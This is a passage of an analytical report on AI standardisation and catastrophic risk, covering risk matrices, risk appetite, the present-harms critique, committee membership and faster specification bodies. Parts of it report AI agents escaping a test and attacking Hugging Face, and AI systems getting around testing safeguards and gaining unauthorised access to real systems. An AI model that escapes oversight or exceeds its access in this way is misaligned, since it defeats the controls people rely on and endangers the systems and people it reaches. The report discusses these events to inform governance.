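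### How a risk matrix can hide a disaster

Many organisations summarise their analysis in a risk matrix. Commonly, they score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The developer in the example might score likelihood as 1 for anything it expects less than once a century and 5 for anything it expects more than once a year. A severity score of 1 could mean that one person is harmed, and a score of 5 that more than 1,000 are. Here is how the biological attack would compare with a small fault in which the model's advice on storing food makes one person ill about twice a year. All the figures are again invented.

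| | Biological attack | Bad food advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or frequency | 1 in 500 a year | Twice a year |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 5 |
| People harmed each time | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Severity score | 5 | 1 |
| **Matrix score** | **5** | **5** |
| **Expected number harmed per year** | **2,000** | **2** |

The matrix ranks the two risks as equal, although the expected harm from the attack is 1,000 times greater. The real gap is even larger, because this comparison counts a case of food poisoning the same as a death. The risks rank equally mainly because the top severity category has no upper limit, so an event that harms a million people scores the same as one that harms 1,001. Uncertainty about the chance of an attack doesn't justify the ranking, because the expected harms would be equal only if that chance were as low as 1 in 500,000 a year.

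A developer could reduce the problem by adding higher severity categories, or by sending every possible mass-casualty event to its board whatever the score. It could also drop the matrix, because ISO 31000 leaves the choice of technique open. IEC 31010, a companion standard on techniques, offers the matrix alongside other options, including full probability distributions. So the example is an argument against a popular tool and does not refute the general standards. It does show that a developer can complete every step of the process and still fail to distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe.

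### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A more serious objection is that the developer itself decides how much risk is acceptable, even if its estimates are right. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation's own governing body defines its risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text bases risk criteria on the organisation's objectives. Its possible treatments include keeping a risk "by informed decision" and even increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. A developer could therefore follow the process correctly while estimating the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 500 a year, judging this acceptable given the expected benefits, recording its reasons and releasing the model.

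Companies also have a reason to set their criteria too high. One method in IEC 31010 is to estimate how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its stability or long-term goals. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. An accident that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 10 million might both bankrupt it, and if so, they would cost its shareholders about the same. Under criteria based on the company's survival, disasters therefore count about the same once they are large enough to bankrupt it, which is roughly the scale where catastrophic risk begins.

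Defenders can reply that this misapplies the standards. In ISO's vocabulary, interested parties include anyone a decision can affect, and an organisation's objectives relate to the needs of all relevant interested parties. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess consequences for society, so a developer that considered only its shareholders would be ignoring part of the text. This is a fair reading, but the standards do not specify how much weight to give strangers' lives against the company's other objectives.

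Their better answer is that the criteria need not come from the company. Under the same vocabulary, criteria can be derived from laws and other standards, and some dangerous industries already do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to less than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,000 years of operation by a single aircraft. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If a public authority set such a limit for AI, a developer following the ISO process would have to compare its estimate with that limit and could not choose a more convenient one.

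Defenders can add that frontier safety frameworks have the same weakness, since developers write their own thresholds. That is true, so the objection is no reason to prefer the frameworks. But the reply also concedes that the general standards have this weakness. They include catastrophic risk in their scope, but they limit it only if someone outside the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

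Even then, a limit on probability is only as reliable as developers' estimates of that probability. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates partly on the known failure rates of components. No such records exist for loss of control, and estimates of how many people would misuse a model to attack others rest largely on judgement. A developer facing a legal limit of one in a million would have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that produced a smaller number, and a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong. For now, a regulator might do better to set limits on what models can do and which safeguards they must have. Those limits would resemble the thresholds in the frontier safety frameworks, but the regulator would set them instead of the developers.

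## The view that present harms should come first

People who hold this view largely accept the safety researchers' description of AI standards, but they think the committees chose their subjects well. They believe a committee should spend its limited meetings and experts on discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and harm to consumers. The best-known advocates include the AI Now Institute, a New York research group on the social effects of AI; the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded; and digital-rights groups such as AlgorithmWatch in Berlin. They write mostly about laws and public debate rather than standards committees, and some have little faith in voluntary bodies. Access Now, another digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020.

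People who want to put present harms first make three independent claims. The first is that present harms are certain and already have victims. The second is that researchers can measure these harms, so committees can write rules that an auditor can check. The third is that talk of catastrophe lets companies decide what everyone else discusses.

### Harms with victims now

When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, DAIR replied that AI's harms are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes the statement, along with examples from DAIR engineer Dylan Baker: exploited labour, stolen data, and the resources that AI consumes. Attributing the harms to people and corporations is useful to a standards committee because its rules must apply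 to someone.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) gives more recent examples from health care and war, where exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged organisations to use it before it is ready. People who don't know the technology well are then more likely to accept its mistakes.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, says in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that if governments wait for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world, they imply that the people already suffering do not count. This argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

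This is a good argument against waiting, but a weaker one for putting present harms first. An engineered pandemic would probably be worst for people with poor housing and no doctor, so concern for the powerless is also a reason to prevent it. A weak standard may also be harder to correct when the risk is catastrophic. If a standard on recruitment software is too weak, the committee can study the complaints and revise it, but it may not get a second attempt at a standard on biological weapons.

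### Harms that a committee can measure

ISO and IEC bar requirements that nobody can verify, but limits on discrimination can be verified easily. If a hiring program picks 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women for interview, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb under which they generally treated a rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. A committee could write a similar limit into a standard, and an auditor with the employer's records could check it in an afternoon.

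Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and contrasts forecasts of extinction with the rigorous studies that researchers have already published on present harms.

But the committee must decide which outcome is fair before it can use the measurement. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants are qualified but only 20 of 100 female applicants are, perhaps because employers had denied women the relevant experience. A program that selected all the qualified applicants and no one else would choose women at 40% of the men's rate and fail the 80% test. To pass, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women.

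Present harms are not always easier to measure than catastrophic ones. Data on sexual images made without consent are scarce, while experiments with volunteers can provide some evidence of how much a model helps a novice with biology. A committee that started with the most measurable subjects might therefore address biological risk before the loss of dignity workers feel under constant surveillance. Ordering the work by measurability is sensible, but how easily a harm can be measured doesn't determine how much it matters.

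### Whether talk of catastrophe sets the agenda

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco firms that fought regulation by asking for more research. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives use a new tactic. They advertise enormous future dangers, which make present ones seem small, and say that only they can control what they have built.

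Kayser-Bril bases the argument on a sequence of events. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement's words and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril does not claim a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the extinction story worked and kept telling it.

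Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that shortly before OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, he suggested that the EU's planned rules on copyright, privacy and police use of AI might force his company out of Europe.

Altman's conduct shows that an executive can find a distant danger easier to discuss than an imminent rule, but not that the discussion changed the rule. Officials had a new reason to think about more capable systems, because ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech. Companies also lobby against regulation whatever they believe about extinction. The AI Act still became law in 2024, with requirements for present uses such as recruitment and policing.

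The same doubt applies to the warnings of September 2026, when several chief executives called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Houser (2026) shares much of that suspicion in *The Other AIs*, but reports that the alarm got more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. States and cities took new action, although a bipartisan safety bill in Congress stalled. California's SB 53 also counts against the distraction claim, since it imposes duties on the companies themselves on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

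Some people who hold this view worry more about who has authority over AI than about which harms get attention. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), an interview with Gebru, appeared two days after the signing of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru accused the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, they want to police themselves so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws.

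This version of the claim could be true even if the danger were real, because a company might sincerely fear its own product and still propose rules that suit it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) makes this argument about a warning from Anthropic, saying that governments should take it seriously but not let it become cover for entrenching American developers.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

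If stories about extinction distract people, those who read them should become less worried about discrimination or job losses. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The total sample was 10,800, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

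The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a study in which some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about possible benefits. The researchers then compared how worried people were about each kind of risk.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They were still much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe. The result is unlikely to reflect sympathy for the doomsday view, because Hoes called that view "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

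The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that fear of one AI risk simply drives out fear of another. But they surveyed individuals, who can be very worried about many things at once. A committee has limited meeting time, and the time it spends on biological weapons is not available for recruitment software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The participants were also members of the public, while committee members are experts, many of whom have employers with an interest in the outcome.

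News stories can also displace each other. A reader who sees a story about extinction may stay just as concerned about discrimination, but she has missed the story that would otherwise have run. That could matter, because *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found in message tests with 1,063 people that public concern rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as disruption to jobs, relationships and mental health. It also reports that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. A company that wanted to avoid public pressure might therefore prefer to talk about extinction, even if this made no one less worried about their job.

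Standards bodies' own records would provide better evidence. A researcher could count the proposals for new work before and after May 2023, sort them by the harm they concern, and note who made them. Fort's finding that committees had done little on frontier systems by 2024 may be only weak evidence against the distraction claim, because standards take so long to write that those finished by then mostly reflect earlier choices.

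### Measures that could serve both sides

Several researchers have argued that the choice between addressing present and future harms is partly unnecessary. In their 2019 article *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that work on making systems robust and understandable helps with both. The habits and institutions that governments develop for today's systems will also shape how they handle later ones.

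In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because they conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A cyberattack on hospitals could involve existing AI and still be extreme. The slow erosion of privacy is fairly certain, but its worst effects may take decades. Because people may use "long-term" to mean any of these things, two people can disagree about priorities while considering different questions.

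Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way for the two groups to work together without resolving their dispute. They borrow the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. If a standards committee took this approach, two members could vote for a clause requiring incident reports without ever discussing extinction, one because she wants to find discrimination and the other because he wants early signs of losing control of AI.

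Another argument is that preventing present harms directly reduces catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that existing AI can make other dangers worse through its effects on politics and society. For example, a population that no longer trusts official information would respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate the size of their effects, so a committee cannot use it to determine how much protection a rule on misinformation would provide.

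Testing, incident reports and outside audits are the obvious common measures. They look less alike once somebody has to write the details:

| Measure | For bias in recruitment software | For help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compare results for groups of real applicants | See how far a model helps novices with harmless stand-in tasks |
| Incident reports | Look for patterns in many small cases, preferably in public | Learn from rare near misses, often in confidence |
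| Outside audit | Statisticians and employment lawyers with the employer's records | Biologists and security experts with early access to the model |
| Threshold | A maximum gap between groups | A level of ability that triggers safeguards or stops release |

A shared clause requiring "appropriate testing" would cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, but developers would learn almost nothing from it about how to test for either. Bias against job applicants and dangerous biological ability need separate limits, because a limit on one would not prevent harm from the other. Rules for frontier developers often apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so they would not cover most recruitment software.

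Budgets cause further conflict. A digital-rights group that can afford only one delegate has to choose between the working group on bias and the one on frontier testing, and few people are expert in both. The agreement that Stix and Maas describe is most useful for general measures, such as a duty to report incidents or legal protection for staff who speak out, and less useful for deciding which tests to fund first.

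### What holders of the view said after the incidents of 2026

Those who put present harms first were divided on long-term risk before the incidents. AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes such risks seriously but argues against focusing only on artificial general intelligence when existing models already need governing. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the subject to visiting someone else's church, but argues that sceptics should take part.

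In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and reports of other attacks followed. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the progressive magazine *The Nation*, argued that these events had settled the question of whether to be afraid. Most established proponents of the present-harms view did not agree. In September, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) responded to the alarm with a passage calling the evidence for doom scenarios thin or even nonexistent. The passage comes from *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and was written before the incidents, so it gives no reason for treating them as weak evidence.

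Moskovitz (2026) quotes Gebru's explanation from an interview with *WIRED*, in which she asks, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She argues that when a bridge collapses, investigators want to know who built it so badly, and that builders need permits to begin with. AI Now Institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026) lists similar statements by the institute's staff. Boyan Milanov blamed companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. Heidy Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims of extinction, and pointed to the rigorous methods that risk assessors already have.

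The incidents therefore changed the examples more than the conclusion. But the remedies now overlap with what safety researchers want. Torres, who has written with Gebru against the ideas behind the race to build superintelligence, objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. A permit would let outsiders check a system before release and refuse to allow it. Those two powers are the subject of the last two of the five questions, which voluntary texts fail most often.

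Gebru's comparison also commits her to a concern with possible future harms as well as present victims. An engineer who applies for a permit has to show that the bridge will carry loads it has never carried, including those from a storm that may not come for a century. The kind of fault to look for remains in dispute. Existing cybersecurity standards might be enough if the attacks were ordinary security failures. But if capable agents tend to work around whatever controls they meet, developers would need to test for that tendency too, and the institutes that put present harms first would have a reason to help write the test.

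## The view that consensus bodies are the wrong instrument

Some critics think it makes little difference which subjects standards committees work on, because a body that works by consensus could not handle catastrophic risk even if every member wanted to. They argue that reaching consensus takes years while models change in months, that there is no agreed way to measure the risk, and that companies write much of the text of the rules that would bind them.

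These critics come from both sides of the dispute over present harms. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, examines companies' influence and is concerned mainly with discrimination and workers' rights. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), write more about measurement and worry about human extinction.

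### Slow agreement, fast models

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi report interviews with 50 experts, including people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing bodies. Their case study was fairness in large language models, so applying their findings to catastrophic risk requires extrapolation. But fairness is one of the more mature subjects in AI governance, and a standard-setting procedure that struggles with it is unlikely to do better with loss of control.

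ITU is among those that put ISO's development time at 18 to 36 months. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, or about one major model every three months. At that rate, a developer would release about six models during an 18-month ISO project and 12 during a 36-month one.

How much this matters depends on the clause. A rule that developers must test each model for dangerous abilities before release will be as sound in three years as it is now, but one that names a particular set of questions about viruses may be useless once every model can answer them. Numerical limits can go out of date just as quickly. Many proposals would regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argue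 that regulators should revise such limits as often as every couple of months. At ISO, the comment period on a committee's draft alone can last longer than that.

ISO has faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation write its own specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even this slow compared with AI development, and they warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text adopted. Bringing in more people slows the work. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers who could not attend regularly and reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Speed and broad representation therefore tend to conflict in a standards body.

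The pace also depends on how much companies want the standard. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Jan Ellsberger, chair of the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, said adopting a standard can take anything from months to several years, and goes faster when industry is more committed. Companies have a reason to finish a standard that lets their products work together, because the products may not sell without it, but they can sell a model without any safety standard. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the EU's AI standards, which the European Commission requested in 2023 and was still waiting for in February 2026. The group has no proof of intent, though companies clearly have an incentive to delay.

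### Nothing firm to standardise

ISO and IEC ban requirements that cannot be verified, which rules out much of what a standard might require on catastrophic risk. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, which some people in the field call an art. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said that such tests could not certify a system as safe.

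A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is also more informative than a high one. Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes might still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A committee could therefore write a defensible rule for clearing weak models, but it would struggle to say when a strong one is too dangerous to release. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Regulators would then not have to prove danger, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

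Because risk is hard to measure, many proposals instead use training compute, the number of calculations performed to train a model, which officials can measure. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues compare, regulation would start at anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Part of this spread arises because the consequences of crossing the threshold differ between proposals. Still, these proposals all favor strict international rules for advanced AI, while a standards committee would also include people who want no limit.

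Some of the missing pieces are value judgments rather than measurements. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards bodies developed around measurable properties of devices and have little tradition of handling social questions. Another noted that a standard based on the American 80% rule for hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. Deciding how much risk of mass death a developer may accept is also a value judgment, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to make it.

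This argument also counts against the alternatives, because legislators and government institutes have no better test than a committee does. But a parliament can give officials the power to stop a release on incomplete evidence, and courts and voters can hold those officials to account for their judgement. A standards committee's rules don't let it write a requirement such as "the model must be safe enough in the opinion of the inspector". The lack of measurement is therefore a good reason not to leave the decision to a standards body.

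### Who sits on the committees

The best-known figures on membership are for JTC 21, the committee that writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. It belongs jointly to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. They publish no list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list from people who said on LinkedIn that they were involved in the committee, people whom others had named in posts, and a few more from sources such as conference pages.

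The search found 143 people, of whom 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. The group also looked at the national committees that publish their members and quoted an older study of ISO.

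| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| European committee, JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, with consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| French national committee | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| British national committee (89 members) | 50% | about 20% | 2% |
| Dutch national committee (52 members) | 58% | no figure | no figure |
| ISO standards in general, 2004 | about half, with consultancies | under 10% | 3% |

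Kroet gives the industry shares for the three national committees. Those figures are more reliable than the European one because they come from official lists. The ISO figures predate almost all work on AI standards, and the group found nothing more recent.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its European list was incomplete and relied on what people said about themselves. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reported more than 200 registered experts, so the list covers less than three-quarters of them. The Commission did not dispute the industry majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

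The committee's own survey gave a different count. A task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs, surveyed the members in March 2025, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter May 2025* (2025). In February 2026, the European Commission said in reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman that the survey showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

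Both counts could be right. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, people outside companies and consultancies make up 45%, or 62% if the 24 consultants are counted as independents. Whether industry has a majority may depend on whom the consultants speak for, and they do not have to name their clients in public. Some of the group's sources said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. The survey's results are on a platform that only participants can open, so outsiders cannot check how it classified people.

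### How a company gets more than one voice

Head counts understate a multinational company's advantage because votes belong to countries. Each national standards body has an AI committee that agrees a position, which a delegation takes to the European or international committee. A firm can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, so a company that persuades several small national committees may influence more votes than a company that sends its best people to a single large committee.

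A company doesn't need many people to influence a standard. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 members follow the work and at most five write the text, so a single well-prepared employee could be a fifth of the writers. Another expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point. It looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

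Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. The rules require them to present the position their national committee has agreed on. Their influence is in the earlier discussion, where they have more time and experience than almost anyone else.

Taking part is expensive for groups without a commercial interest. They may have to pay a membership fee to a national body, and experts usually cover their own travel. One person from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. One person Roberts and Ziosi interviewed estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is at least as long as the shortest ISO project. Another compared well-paid company staff who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours.

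EU law tries to correct this by funding four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The funding is modest. ETUC, which represents workers, gets about €366,000 a year for its work on standards across all industries, according to the European Commission. The four organisations can join the discussions but have no vote and no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings. None of them represents people whose main concern is catastrophic risk. A safety researcher has to join through a national body, without such a grant, and spend a year or two learning the procedure while the models change.

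Corporate Europe Observatory's sources gave examples of how corporate influence shapes standards. An expert who sits on both the European and the international committees said that ISO/IEC standards often contain only recommendations because companies lobby against requirements, which cost them money. The same expert objected to the definition of risk in those standards, under which a company could have weighed people's rights against its own profits. The Europeans challenged the definition when they tried to use it for a law, though nobody on the international committee had done so before. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting the AI Act's quality management rules, so the companies did not get everything they wanted.

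Other facts also make the case for capture less clear. The organisation for small firms chairs the working group writing the European standard on AI risk management. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers, and the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standards. In November 2026, the ombudsman ruled on a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. She found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She nevertheless urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

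Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal standards bodies, which may be the more awkward finding for catastrophic risk. These developers had no tradition of taking part, and unlike internet companies they did not need common standards for their products to work. The companies that draft the standards are mostly older ones such as Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei. Some of these also build frontier models, so the criticism that companies write their own rules still has force. But without the other leading developers, a committee also lacks people who know how the most capable models behave.

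### What they would put in its place

People who hold this view propose different remedies, partly because they object to different things. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, mainly objects to private bodies making political decisions. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes keeping standards committees but making EU laws substantive enough to leave them little to interpret. It also proposes a scrutiny board inside the Commission to check that no proposed product law delegates lawmaking.

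Scholefield and colleagues would rely on government testing institutes. They propose a treaty under which any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute must accept audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and, unlike a standards committee, could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

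National leaders have taken some steps towards international oversight. The Finnish President's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement from September, says that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. It also asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

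The statement stayed open for further signatures, and by 22 September leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, 2026, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*). This is a serious gap because most of the companies that would have to submit to testing are in those two countries. The statement is also not binding, and "explore creating" is a very weak commitment.

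It still includes standards in two of its three requests, but proposes that governments and an international institution take the lead in writing them. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for common standards on measuring capabilities and assessing risks, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Nobody can compare incident reports from different countries without such a definition, and slow consensus bodies are good at writing definitions.

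### Whether law and government would do better

Defenders of the committees reply that someone has to write the technical detail a law needs. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic of corporate standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that regulations would be even more complex if legislators had to settle every technical point themselves. The people who know the detail often work for the companies. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for conflict-of-interest rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, the Commission answered that such rules would exclude the firms that supply AI systems, along with their expertise. The need for that expertise is a reason to hear from companies but a much weaker reason to let them draft the standards, because officials could consult a company's engineers and then write the text themselves.

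Legislation is not obviously faster. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, which is longer than the longest ISO schedule. A treaty among states usually needs consensus too, and a government that dislikes the draft can stay out. Law has an advantage after it passes, because legislators can let an official body change a number without passing a new law. Scholefield and colleagues give three examples for compute thresholds: the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a Californian bill, SB 1047. Only the AI Act is in force. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

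Companies also lobby governments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes large technology firms fiercely resisting rules on the most advanced models. For those models, the EU at first organised the drafting of a code of practice itself instead of relying on a standards committee. The group complained that model providers got workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Moving the work from a private committee to a public authority changes who has the final say, but the same companies will lobby that authority too.

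### Slow bodies and fast ones

Roberts and Ziosi accept most of the complaint that standards bodies are too slow, but still want to keep them. They consider replacing them with newer organisations, as happened when ISO tried and failed to set the rules for the internet. They doubt this would work for AI safety, because internet companies needed common rules to connect their networks, while AI companies will not agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. The traditional bodies can supply some of that pressure through their ties to governments and their certification schemes. Trying to make ISO much faster would weaken its consensus procedure and still not let it keep up.

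Roberts and Ziosi instead propose a division of labour. Formal standards bodies would write high-level rules on well-established problems, or "trailing-edge" issues, and concentrate on processes and management. Faster specialist bodies, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, would write and update the detailed technical specifications.

For biological risk, an ISO standard might require a developer to test every model before release with a current, recognised method, record the result and show it to an outside auditor. A safety institute would publish the method and revise it every few months as models improved. The auditor would check that the developer had used the latest version. The standard would be slow to revise, but it would contain nothing that goes out of date quickly, and the committee writing it would not have to agree on what the test should be.

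This does much to solve the problem of speed. It helps less with measurement, since an institute can replace a poor test quickly but may only have another poor test to replace it with. It also moves the most important decisions into the specification, so the dispute over who writes the rules starts again there. The fast bodies include associations of AI companies, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that the fast bodies as a group work more closely with developers than the formal standards bodies do. Government institutes would be more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the ISO/IEC committee's relationships with the safety institutes appeared weak, while it already had formal links to the Partnership on AI and to MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes tests.

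## What the Partnership on AI, the IEEE and MLCommons have done about advanced AI

The Partnership on AI and MLCommons, two of the faster bodies that could supply detailed specifications, already publish guidance and tests for large models. The IEEE, an engineers' association with nearly half a million members, writes formal standards and works more slowly. But it was the first of the three to publish recommendations on superintelligence, in 2016, and it dropped them in 2019.

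### Who founded and pays for the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote for Google's subsidiary DeepMind that the founders wanted a forum for open discussion and best practices on the hardest ethical questions. The founders made similarly broad promises in their eight tenets, including to benefit as many people as possible, protect privacy and make AI robust and reliable, but did not mention catastrophe or superintelligence.

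Some people who worried about those subjects still welcomed the Partnership. Conn (2016) called it exciting in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, and noted that Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the Partnership's leaders, was also a scientific adviser to the institute. Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined the Partnership in May 2017, listed seven themes for its work, starting with safety-critical AI and including fairness, labour and AI for social good.

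The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists partners concerned with long-term risk, including the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also lists the AI Now Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which are more concerned with present harms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are partners. Anthropic is not listed, although its staff have helped with the Partnership's guidance.

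The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows revenue of about $9.0 million for 2024. In 2023, the Partnership received $6.5 million and spent $1.5 million more than that. In 2025, companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropic funders the rest.

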